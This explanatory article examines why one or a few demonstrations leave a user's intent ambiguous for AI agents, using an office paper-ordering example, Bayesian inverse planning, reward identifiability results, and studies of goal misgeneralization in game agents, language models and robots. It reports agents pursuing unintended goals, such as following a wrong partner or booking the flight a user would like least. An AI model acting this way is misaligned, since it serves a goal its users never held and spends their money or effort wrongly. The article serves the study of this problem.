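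The altered tasks in both studies came with new instructions, and *Work2Skill* also gave its agent a standing reminder that the user's instruction takes priority over the skill. The results therefore support only the claim that a well-written skill leaves the agent free to do something slightly different when the user asks for it, for example when the manager requests two boxes of recycled paper this month. They don't cover changes that come without a new instruction, such as a rise in Norden's price to $58.

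### Grouping the steps

Another line of work keeps the recorded steps and changes only how the agent sees them. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 tasks in Google Slides. (Lieberman also built Tinker.) Of these tasks, 42 had precise instructions and 43 had vague ones, such as "make this slide look more professional". The model attempted each task three times without a demonstration and three times with each of four versions of the same demonstration. It passed a task in a given condition if at least two of the three attempts succeeded.

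The simplest version was a numbered list of clicks and keystrokes. The second also labeled each step by type of action. The third grouped the steps under subgoals, so the keystrokes for making a title bold appeared under "Apply bold formatting". The last version kept these groups, marked the values that might vary, and added *preconditions* and *postconditions*, which are statements of what must be true before and after a step runs.

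| Demonstration | Vague tasks passed | Share of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 76.7% |
| Numbered list | 37 | 86.0% |
| List with type labels | 37 | 86.0% |
| Steps grouped under subgoals | 39 | 90.7% |
| Groups, conditions and marked values | 39 | 90.7% |

The increase from 76.7% to 90.7% is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it compares grouped steps with no demonstration. With either grouped steps or a plain list, the model passed the same six tasks that it had failed by itself. But the plain list also caused it to fail two tasks that it had passed without help. In one, it had to make a title and subtitle consistent, and it confused the steps for the two. With grouped steps, it passed both tasks. That is a reason to prefer grouping, especially since software can do it automatically, though a difference on two tasks is weak evidence.

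On the precise tasks, the demonstrations made almost no difference overall, but on two of them the model passed every time without a demonstration and failed every time with one, whatever the format. Xing and colleagues explain that the demonstrations contained colors or coordinates that didn't match the task. In a small-scale case of misgeneralization, the model apparently copied a value from the example even though it also had precise, correct instructions. Marking the variable values didn't prevent this.

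Preconditions and postconditions brought no measurable improvement, but the experiment gave them hardly any chance to help, so it is weak evidence against having an agent check whether a routine still applies. The researchers reset the presentation to a known state before every run, so a precondition such as "Presentation open on slide 1" was always true. The model also wrote its whole plan at once, as commands for the Google Slides programming interface, and software then executed them. The model never looked at the presentation between steps, so it could not compare a postcondition with the result. All the conditions in the published example concern the state of the presentation, not whether anyone still wants the slide.

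### Editable workflows and live screens

Since the model has to guess, one remedy is to make its guesses easy to correct. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that displays a demonstration as a diagram, with one box for each part of the task. Each box has its own agent, and users can rewrite that agent's instructions or add, delete and reconnect boxes. This comes close to what Lau had asked for, a description of the procedure that ordinary users can understand and change.

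Twelve people tried it on social media posts, trip planning and a search for news. They were satisfied with the first result in 9 of 12 cases when they demonstrated the task, 7 of 12 when they wrote a prompt and 10 of 12 when they built the diagram by hand, so demonstration had no clear advantage. Participants found it less demanding than writing prompts for the harder tasks, though. All twelve adapted their workflow to a similar task within two attempts.

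Some participants rearranged the boxes before running anything, but participants typically corrected an agent's instructions only after seeing a bad result, such as a trip with the wrong departure information. Only two of the twelve said they had noticed the diagram changing while they gave their demonstration. Editing seems to work well when someone looks at the output, but the manager handed over the job so that she wouldn't have to.

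A different remedy is to train the agent not to rely too heavily on the demonstration. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) divides a demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal and a test for completion. The agent gets a checklist of all the subtasks but sees detailed steps only for the current one, and the live screen takes priority over those steps. Its training included demonstrations that only partly matched the screen and others unrelated to it, so that it would learn when to ignore them. The team also left out minor steps, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, to stop the agent from simply copying.

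With a demonstration of the same task, the agent fully completed 35% of attempts on a set of 33 office tasks, compared with 17% without one. On 30 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, its average score rose from 40 to 66. The team had picked tasks that the agent failed on its own and a stronger agent could solve, which left plenty of room for improvement, but scores still fell on four of the 30. The team suspects that the agent misapplied the demonstration or that the demonstration conflicted with what was on the screen.

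The *UI-Mate* team recorded 45 demonstrations of related tasks but has so far tried only ten of them, in a pilot. The demonstrations helped on balance after the researchers repeated the relevant segment to match the number of items in the new task, but the results were still unstable. SMARTedit's users had a similar difficulty with loops, because one pass through a list doesn't show how many passes the next list will need.

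Giving priority to the live screen wouldn't help the manager with the price. The screen shows $58, but the subtask is only "add the Norden paper to the cart", so it is complete once the paper is in the cart, whatever the price.

### What never gets into the recording

During the demonstration, the manager may have looked at the store brand and decided against it because it jams the printer. The screenshot would show the store brand on the page, but not whether she rejected it or never noticed it. If she opened its page, read a review and went back, the recording would contain some evidence of her decision, but the skill might not. The *Work2Skill* policy has the model remove "retries or idle actions that do not teach recovery", and the annotators for *UI-Mate* also cut redundant steps. OpenAI recommends keeping demonstrations short. These practices make the procedure cleaner, but they would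 also tend to remove a short visit to another product's page.

A recording contains even less evidence of the demonstrator's limits. The manager might be willing to pay up to $40 for Norden and then switch, but at $24 she had no reason to act differently from someone with a limit of $30 or no limit. The model could suggest a figure, but under the *Work2Skill* policy it must not invent conditions for success. It must also leave out values specific to one occasion, so it might well drop the $24, and a later agent would then have nothing to compare $58 with. The restaurant skill has a similar gap. The demonstrator looked up fallback restaurants in case Cotogna was full, but Cotogna had a table, and the skill has no step for booking a fallback.

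The reason for the whole task is usually missing as well. Li and colleagues admit that their system, like most others, mainly captures how people carry out actions and leaves out much of the context that would explain why. They propose recording speech and eye movements and having the system ask questions. Eye movements might show that the manager compared prices, but the system could learn that she buys paper because the office prints only if it asked or she happened to mention it. The "when to use" entry in her skill, "The monthly order is due," doesn't give this reason, and it will be true every month whether or not the office still has a printer.

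## Why a few demonstrations leave the intent open

To turn the manager's six lines into a skill, a language model has to write either "the Norden paper" or "the cheapest paper". Psychologists who study how people understand each other's behavior have a way to calculate how strongly one recording supports each phrase, and machine-learning researchers use much the same method.

### Working backwards from an action

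Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter. Planning leads from a goal to actions, and an observer has to work in the opposite direction. Bayes' rule does this:

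P(intent | actions) ∝ P(actions | intent) × P(intent).

The last term is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave the intent before seeing anything. The term before it is the *likelihood*, the probability of these actions if the person had that intent. The observer multiplies the two for every intent considered, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

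To calculate a likelihood, the observer needs a model of how people choose. Baker and colleagues use a noisy-rational model, in which people tend to pick the action that serves their goal best but sometimes pick another, and bad choices are rarer than slightly worse ones:

P(a | intent) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′)).

Here U(a) is how well action a serves the intent, and the sum covers every available action. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows she picks the best action more reliably.

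The researchers showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals to test whether people reason this way. They paused each animation partway and asked where the dot was heading. The volunteers rated goals A and B about equally likely as long as the path was about the shortest route to both. The uncertainty disappeared once the dot had passed a wall and stepped toward one of them. If the wall had a gap and the dot went around it, the volunteers doubted much earlier that it was heading for B, because it had passed up a shortcut to B. The model's predictions closely matched these ratings.

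The manager's recording is like the early part of that path, because the page listed no cheaper box that she could have turned down.

The best-fitting version of the model in this experiment allowed the goal to change along the way, which gives recent moves more weight than old ones. The calculations below treat the manager's intent as fixed, so they overstate how informative an old recording is.

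An inferred goal is more useful than a copied movement because it still applies when the surroundings change. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), the same three researchers used inferred goals to predict what someone would do under new constraints. If an agent knew that the manager wanted the cheapest paper, it could buy the right box at any price and from any page, but that goal is hard to infer from the recording.

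### The paper order in numbers

Suppose an agent considers four intents before the demonstration, with these priors: take the first result (0.05), buy Norden (0.35), buy the cheapest A4 paper (0.30), or buy any box under $30 (0.30). The first is low because few people want a box for its place on a page, but the other numbers are only illustrative. Suppose also that eight boxes cost less than $30 and that the manager makes no mistakes.

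If she wanted the first result, or Norden, or the cheapest paper, she was certain to click the box she did, so the likelihood is 1. If any box under $30 would do, she could have clicked any of the eight, so the likelihood is 1/8. Multiplying these likelihoods by the priors gives 0.05, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.0375, and dividing by their total of 0.7375 gives the second row of this table.

| Evidence | First result | Norden | Cheapest | Any under $30 |
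|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One ordinary order | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Ten identical orders | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| One ordinary order, then one with an advertisement in first place | 0 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| One ordinary order, then one with Norden neither first nor cheapest | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

One order is fairly good evidence against "any box under $30", because it would be a coincidence for someone with that intent to pick this particular box. It doesn't separate the other three intents, because each has a likelihood of 1. The odds of "Norden" against "cheapest" therefore stay at 7 to 6 after the demonstration. Further identical orders only make "any box under $30" less likely, so the probability of "Norden" approaches 0.50 but never exceeds it. If the priors of "Norden" and "cheapest" were swapped, "cheapest" would still be ahead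 after a hundred identical orders.

A single order in which Norden is neither first nor cheapest is stronger evidence than all those repeats. It raises the probability of "Norden" to 0.99 if it follows an ordinary order, and to 0.90 by itself. The probabilities differ because "any box under $30" requires a one-in-eight coincidence for each order, so it needs two in the first case and one in the second.

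People also make mistakes. Suppose the page lists ten boxes, and U is 1 for a box that fits the intent and 0 for the others. With β = 5, someone who wants one particular box clicks it 94% of the time, and the 0.99 falls to 0.98. With β = 3, she clicks it only 69% of the time, and the 0.99 falls to 0.93. A choice that contradicts an intent makes that intent less probable but doesn't eliminate it, as it would in a version space.

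To predict a new choice, Baker and colleagues average over the possible goals, weighting each by its probability. In the month when an advertisement is in first place, Norden costs $58 and the store brand costs $22. After one ordinary order, this method gives Norden a probability of 0.47 and the store brand about 0.41. An agent that goes with the most probable choice will spend $58, even though the method gives a 0.53 probability that the manager would have bought something else.

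The 0.99 probability for "Norden" still leaves open whether there is a price limit, because orders at $24 can't reveal one. If the agent splits "Norden" into "Norden at any price" and "Norden up to about $40" and gives each a prior of 0.175, each will have a probability of about 0.49 after the more informative pair of orders.

The low figure for "any box under $30" also depends on the assumption that a shopper with this intent picks at random among the eight boxes. A busy person might instead take the first acceptable box, which was Norden on the day of the recording. All four intents would then have a likelihood of 1, and the agent would learn nothing from the demonstration.

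### Many wishes, one behavior

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* study a more general form of this problem. Their software infers from a person's behavior a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person wants it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes every reward function for which a given behavior is the best possible. There is always more than one. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behavior, because no outcome is then better than another.

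Suppose a box is worth w₁ to the manager if it is Norden, plus w₂ if it is the cheapest, and a box with neither property is worth nothing to her. On the day of the recording, she chose a box with both properties over boxes with neither, which shows only that w₁ + w₂ is greater than zero. Weights of 1 and 0 fit, and so do 0 and 1. Weights of 3 and −2 also fit, and would describe a manager who strongly prefers Norden and dislikes buying the cheapest box.

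*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ambiguity can remain even with infinite data. The ambiguity is often harmless. If all the rewards that fit lead to the same action, it doesn't matter which one the software picks. The manager is in this situation as long as the page and the prices stay the same.

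Problems arise when software learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. If the new environment contains mostly situations that could not arise in the old one, the software's inferences about them depend mainly on the built-in biases of its learning method. For example, an agent that has only seen Norden at $24 faces such a situation when a page lists it at $58.

Even small changes can cause trouble. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot-like agent on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Here is one way to fill in the numbers:

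| Where the agent ends up | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward, trying to go right on the slippery floor earns 1 point on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. An observer could therefore watch the agent there forever without learning which reward it has. If the floor becomes dry and every move goes where the agent intends, the best move is right under Reward 1 and left under Reward 2.

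Skalse and Abate prove that, under all the standard models of behavior, demonstrations can leave the intent open when conditions change. If actions lead to even slightly different outcomes in the new environment, some rewards fit the old behavior equally well but differ as much as possible in the new environment. The same is true if the software discounts future rewards at a different rate from the demonstrator.

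These are worst-case results, so they give little indication of how often a sensible learning method would go wrong. Reward 2 is an odd thing to want, and Skalse and Abate note that some of the problems disappear if the software considers only a restricted class of rewards that includes the true one. The proof about changed outcomes also relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, as in the table, and not just on the action itself. But excluding odd rewards wouldn't resolve the ambiguity in the paper order, because "Norden" and "cheapest" are both ordinary things to want.

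### Preferences and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the manager's choices are a fairly reliable guide to what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her "planner", which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases. An observer knows only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward, so without assumptions about the planner, behavior can't rule out any reward.

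For example, the manager might want to do exactly what she does and be perfectly rational about it. She might want nothing and produce these clicks anyway. Or she might want the opposite of what she does and always choose the worst way to get it. All three explanations fit her recording, and more recordings wouldn't help, because explanations of the same kind would fit those too.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The three strange explanations are close to the minimum, since each is little more than a description of the behavior. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length. So a reasonable account in which the manager wants Norden and is fairly good at getting it is about as simple as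 one in which she wants to avoid Norden and is fairly bad at avoiding it.

This result holds only for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. The researchers also claim that a realistic account of a person would be more complex than the strange ones, because it would have to specify the form and strength of each bias. They support this claim with qualitative arguments but do not prove it.

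Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that software would need only a few of them. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner from data instead. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that this approach has significant practical challenges.

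An agent that buys paper can safely ignore the possibility that the manager hates everything she orders. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that she wants the cheapest paper but buys Norden out of habit, without checking the other prices. Suppose this explanation has a prior of 0.05, taken from the prior for "cheapest". After an ordinary order and one in which Norden is neither first nor cheapest, the probability that she wants Norden is 0.86, compared with 0.99 when habit is left out. More orders will hardly raise it, because habit and preference produce the same clicks on every page. If she is buying out of habit, she would be happier with an agent that bought the cheapest paper instead of copying her.

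The noisy-rational model cannot represent such a habit, because it assumes that the best choice is always the most frequent one. Skalse and Abate show that, with unlimited data from a fixed environment, software that uses the model will still learn which actions are best if they really are the person's most frequent choices, even if the model is wrong about how often she makes mistakes. When her most frequent choice is itself a mistake, the software will treat it as what she wants.

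### Teaching or just working

The likelihood of a recording also depends on whether the manager was trying to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use the example of cooking a chicken. Someone just making dinner cooks it efficiently and avoids contaminating other food, while someone teaching a beginner might make a point of washing her hands where the beginner can see.

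In their model, a person who is just doing a task chooses in the noisy-rational way. A teacher favors demonstrations that would lead an observer to the right reward:

P(demonstration | R, teaching) ∝ P(R | demonstration)^α.

The larger α is, the more strongly she favors the most informative demonstrations.

In one experiment, researchers analyzed how 58 people moved through a grid of colored tiles to reach a goal. Some colors were safe and others took away points. One group played for points. The researchers told the other group that someone would watch their moves and then use that knowledge on a different grid. This second group visited a greater variety of safe tiles and went back over tiles far more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. Going back and forth doesn't help a player reach the goal, but it shows an observer which tiles are safe. A standard inference algorithm built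 on the assumption that people were only doing the task learned the true rewards better from the teaching group.

These people lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. An office manager has less reason to take extra steps on a supplier's website for the agent's benefit. If she does, the clean-up that the *Work2Skill* policy requires may remove some of them. It could also remove pauses and repetitions. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out in another paper that these can carry special significance in a demonstration when both sides understand that it is one.

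An agent that assumes it is watching a lesson can also draw conclusions from what the manager leaves out. Suppose a teacher who wanted the cheapest paper would sort the results by price four times out of five to make that clear. The recording contains no sorting, so the likelihood for "cheapest" falls from 1 to 0.2. After one ordinary order, the probability of "Norden" is then 0.70 instead of 0.47, and the probability of "cheapest" is 0.12 instead of 0.41. But if the manager was just ordering paper, she had no reason to sort a page that already had the cheapest box at the top, so the lack of sorting doesn't justify the agent's added confidence.

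Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it does more harm to mistake someone who is just doing a task for a teacher, or to make the opposite mistake. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking is equally likely to use either, while a teacher always walks on the grass. The person uses the pavement. If the robot started with even odds, it should now put the probability that grass is allowed at one third if it assumes she is just walking, and at zero if it assumes she is teaching.

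They prove that one of the two errors is never the worse one. Let H₀ be a person who is just doing the task and H₁ a person who is teaching. R₀ and R₁ are robots that assume H₀ and H₁ respectively, and U is how well a person and a robot do together. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well with R₀ as not teaching. So treating a teacher as an ordinary worker is at least as good as treating an ordinary worker as a teacher.

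When Milli and Dragan tested the robots on the data from the tile experiment, R₀ was more accurate than R₁ even with people who were trying to teach, though in that case the difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because not everyone teaches the way the model predicts. In the teaching group, the teaching model was the better description for only 70% of people. In simulations, this mixture lowered R₁'s accuracy to 90%, which was not enough to explain the whole result.

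A more accurate model of people won't necessarily make their intent clearer. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. For example, it might gain accuracy by predicting details unrelated to anyone's goal.

The manager knows that the software is recording her, but she also needs paper, so she is probably teaching and working at once. The tile experiment had only eight possible reward functions, and a supplier's website is much more complicated. Still, both the proof and the data suggest that the agent should treat her recording as ordinary work and infer little from what she didn't do.

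### Choosing better evidence

Ho and colleagues illustrate good teaching with two sets of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Both sets are correct, but a beginner who gets the first would probably conclude that "even number" means 2. Ten identical paper orders have the same weakness as the first set, because they don't show what can vary.

Varied demonstrations help only if the remaining possible intents would lead to different choices in them. The manager doesn't control the supplier's prices, but she could give a second demonstration on another supplier's website, where Norden costs more than a rival brand. To learn about her price limit, the agent would need an example in which Norden is expensive enough for her to consider switching.

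*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when people's choices are noisily rational, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, as long as the reward is the same in all of them. In the manager's case, the odds that she picks Norden over some ordinary box on the original page depend on w₁ + w₂. On a page where the store brand is the cheapest, the odds that she picks Norden over the store brand depend on w₁ − w₂. The agent can calculate each weight from the sum and the difference. But it would have to watch many orders to estimate those odds accurately, and the manager wants to demonstrate the task only once or twice.

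The manager could give her reason. Suppose someone who wants the cheapest paper has a 50% chance of mentioning it during a demonstration, and someone with a different intent has a 1% chance of saying the same thing. If she says "I always take the cheapest" during one ordinary order, the probability of "cheapest" rises from 0.41 to 0.97. She can also describe situations that have never come up. "I'd switch if it went over $40" distinguishes the two versions of "Norden", which no order at $24 could do, and gives the agent a limit it might not have considered.

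Explanations can also leave the intent unclear. *Show or Tell?* compares them with demonstrations in a cooperative teaching game. Differences in what the teacher and the learner perceived reduced the effectiveness of language more than that of demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. On the supplier's website, "I take the one at the top" is true on the day of the recording but would later lead the agent to the advertised product. "The cheapest" might mean the lowest price per box or the lowest price per sheet. If all the boxes were the same size that day, the agent couldn't determine which she meant from either the recording or the remark.

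## Goal misgeneralization in trained agents

Agents that learn by trial and error can also end up with the wrong goal. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer writes a reward function, the agent tries actions, and a training algorithm makes the actions that earned reward more likely. The agent isn't given the developer's reasons for the rewards, so if two goals would earn the same rewards throughout training, it may learn either one.

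*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines this failure as an agent trained on a reward R earning little R after its environment changes, while still acting capably and appearing to maximize some other reward, R′. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new environment, so that a different prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the task well. Both definitions concern behavior and don't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

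An agent that has lost its ability behaves less coherently. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The earlier team distinguishes this failure from goal misgeneralization by calculating whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, one agent walked reliably to the place where its target used to be, and the calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for another agent, which had memorized a single path and got stuck when it started from a different square.

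A badly specified reward is a separate problem, in which the agent scores highly on the reward as written but the developers wrote the wrong one. In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be correct, but the agent scores poorly on it once conditions change. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen to the same system. The distinction is hard to apply to the paper order because the manager never wrote a reward, and her demonstration is both the specification and the training data.

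### The coin at the end of the level

The first experiments used simple video games with randomly generated levels. The researchers trained agents on thousands of levels, then changed one feature that had been the same in all of them.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin always at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | ran to the right-hand end, mostly ignoring the coin |
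| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | reward for reaching a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agents still dodged monsters and found their way through unfamiliar mazes. In the last game, they earned reward only for opening chests. Picking up every key had been a good policy in training, where keys were scarce, but half the keys in the test were useless.

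It is hard to say whether the CoinRun agent had learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behavior better. But the part of its network that predicts future reward gave the highest value to standing next to the wall, so that part had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses actions.

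A count of successes can hide this kind of failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The coin is often on the way to the right-hand end, so the agent picks it up in passing. A routine that buys Norden would also look good by this measure, because Norden is the cheapest in most months.

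The levels already varied a great deal, but the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it much more often. The problem was harder to fix in the cheese task, where the agent kept using location as a guide until the researchers moved the cheese around within quite a large region near the corner.

### Following the wrong partner

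Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

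Unlike the coin agent, this one had evidence of its mistake during the run, because its input included the reward it had just received. It kept following its partner despite the repeated penalties. Following the partner had always worked in training, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop.

The same team produced a small example with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the model evaluated an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking the user for their values. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked, "What's 6?" The prompt had told it to answer once it knew all the values, but in every example it had asked something first. Gopher is an old model, and a current one would probably answer 8. Still, Claude Sonnet 4 apparently made a similar mistake when it copied details from a demonstration in Xing and colleagues'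 slide experiment.

Their closest case to the paper order is a toy example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past bookings by finding weights for cost, stops and night flights that explain her choices. Both times she took the only non-stop flight on the list, which happened to leave at night and was not the cheapest. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2, which also predict both bookings. It therefore favors expensive night flights, and from a new list it books the flight she would like least.

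### Copying the wrong cause

In *imitation learning*, a network learns without a reward to predict what an expert would do from what the expert could see, and then acts on its predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's braking very well. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light won't come on until somebody brakes. With the dashboard covered, the same kind of network learns to brake for pedestrians.

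Extra information can make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game and gave one of them the car's recent path as an additional input. That network was better at predicting the expert's actions in recordings it hadn't trained on. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

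The recent path shows what the driver has just been doing, and drivers mostly keep doing it, so the imitator learns to repeat the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A car that has stopped may then stay stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several such cases and concludes that they remain a hazard, because each has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

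If the manager's agent had access to her order history, it could learn to copy her previous order, because that rule would predict her past orders almost perfectly. Once the agent did the buying, its own orders would enter the history and it would copy those too, so it could repeat one wrong order every month.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy begins with a network that can act on any subset of its inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each is a hypothesis about what the expert was responding to. The software can use trial runs to test which subsets earn the most reward, or it can find situations where different subsets lead to different actions and ask the expert what to do. On two simple control tasks, trial runs identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. In the Atari games they also tested, only trial runs worked. Trial runs would be a problem for a shopping agent because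 they would place real orders.

### Robots that repeat a learned motion

The largest recent body of evidence comes from robots that learn from demonstrations. Many of them use a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Researchers commonly test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) note in *RageVLA* that each task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout. The test layouts are nearly the same too, and leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

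In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three robot models on changed scenes and instructions. When they moved the objects, two models failed completely, and the third, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing, it picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for where it usually stood. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed the movement.

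Zhou and colleagues call this rote memorization. If the arm were only repeating stored movements, like a macro that clicks at fixed coordinates, the failure would count as lost ability, like that of the agent with one memorized path. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complicated pattern in 381 runs of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. The robot carried out the original task in 52% of runs and another task from its training in 15%. Its movements became incoherent in only 4%.

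When two objects were swapped, the arm often went to whatever now stood in the named object's old place. When the target was moved by 10 centimeters, the arm followed it. When both changes were combined, the arm tracked the shifted object in all nine runs, but it was the wrong object. The robot could see and adjust its grip but had the wrong rule for choosing an object, which makes these runs look much more like goal misgeneralization than a failure of perception or control. Similarly, a routine that clicks the first result can find the list wherever the site has moved it, but then buys the advertised product at the top.

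Some early scores understated the models' performance. On the public leaderboard, π0.5 succeeded in about 1% of tests that changed the task, but Singh and Kanjilal explain that this figure depends on which instruction the software gives the model. In an independent evaluation that used the instruction stored with the changed task, π0.5 succeeded 26% of the time. Training also affects the scores. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) reports a 47% success rate for a version of π0.5 on moved objects, and 72% when the model also receives the target's 3D location.

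Newer systems do much better. The system in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) averages 45% success across moved objects and changed tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal's robot averages 55% on the same two kinds of change. They generated more than 130,000 training runs from the LIBERO demonstrations, with the objects and furniture in new places, and gave the robot a list of where everything was. To check that it used the list, they shuffled the positions in it without changing the camera images, and success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

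Chen and colleagues selectively added demonstrations in which the same instruction called for a different movement because the scene was different, and trained the model on matching pairs. Success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot, with 400 demonstrations in either case, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. Adding more demonstrations of the original kind did not have this effect. Even when the model was trained on all of the original data instead of a quarter of it, success on swapped objects and changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the ordinary tests.

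For some tasks, the researchers first made the new scenes by mirroring the old ones front to back. The two versions looked much alike on camera but required different movements, and success on the unchanged tasks fell from 94% to 24%. A contrasting example helps only if the learner can see what called for the different action. Suppose the manager gives a second demonstration in which she looks at the paper and buys nothing, because the office is closed for August. The supplier's page looks the same as before, so the recording would seem to contradict her first one.

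### How rare can the telling cases be?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how many contrasting cases an agent needs. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly on it and still do badly on the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds the best possible agent and usually stops at one whose average score is within some small margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong goal falls within that margin, and training can stop there.

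The alternative, minimax-regret training, judges an agent by its worst level instead of its average. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best achievable score minus its own score. During training, a second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that always acted optimally would have zero regret on every level. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of that ideal, its regret is at most ε on every level, including levels that almost never come up in ordinary training.

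The researchers tested this in three games similar to the earlier mazes. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal unless enough levels distinguished it from the intended one, about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the maze with cheese in a corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels did so. The strongest method worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

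However, the strongest method calculated the best achievable score exactly, which is possible in a toy maze but rarely elsewhere. When the same method had to estimate that score in keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom scored well on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the program underestimated how much better they could have done. If training contained no distinguishing levels, the methods succeeded only when the second program could create some.

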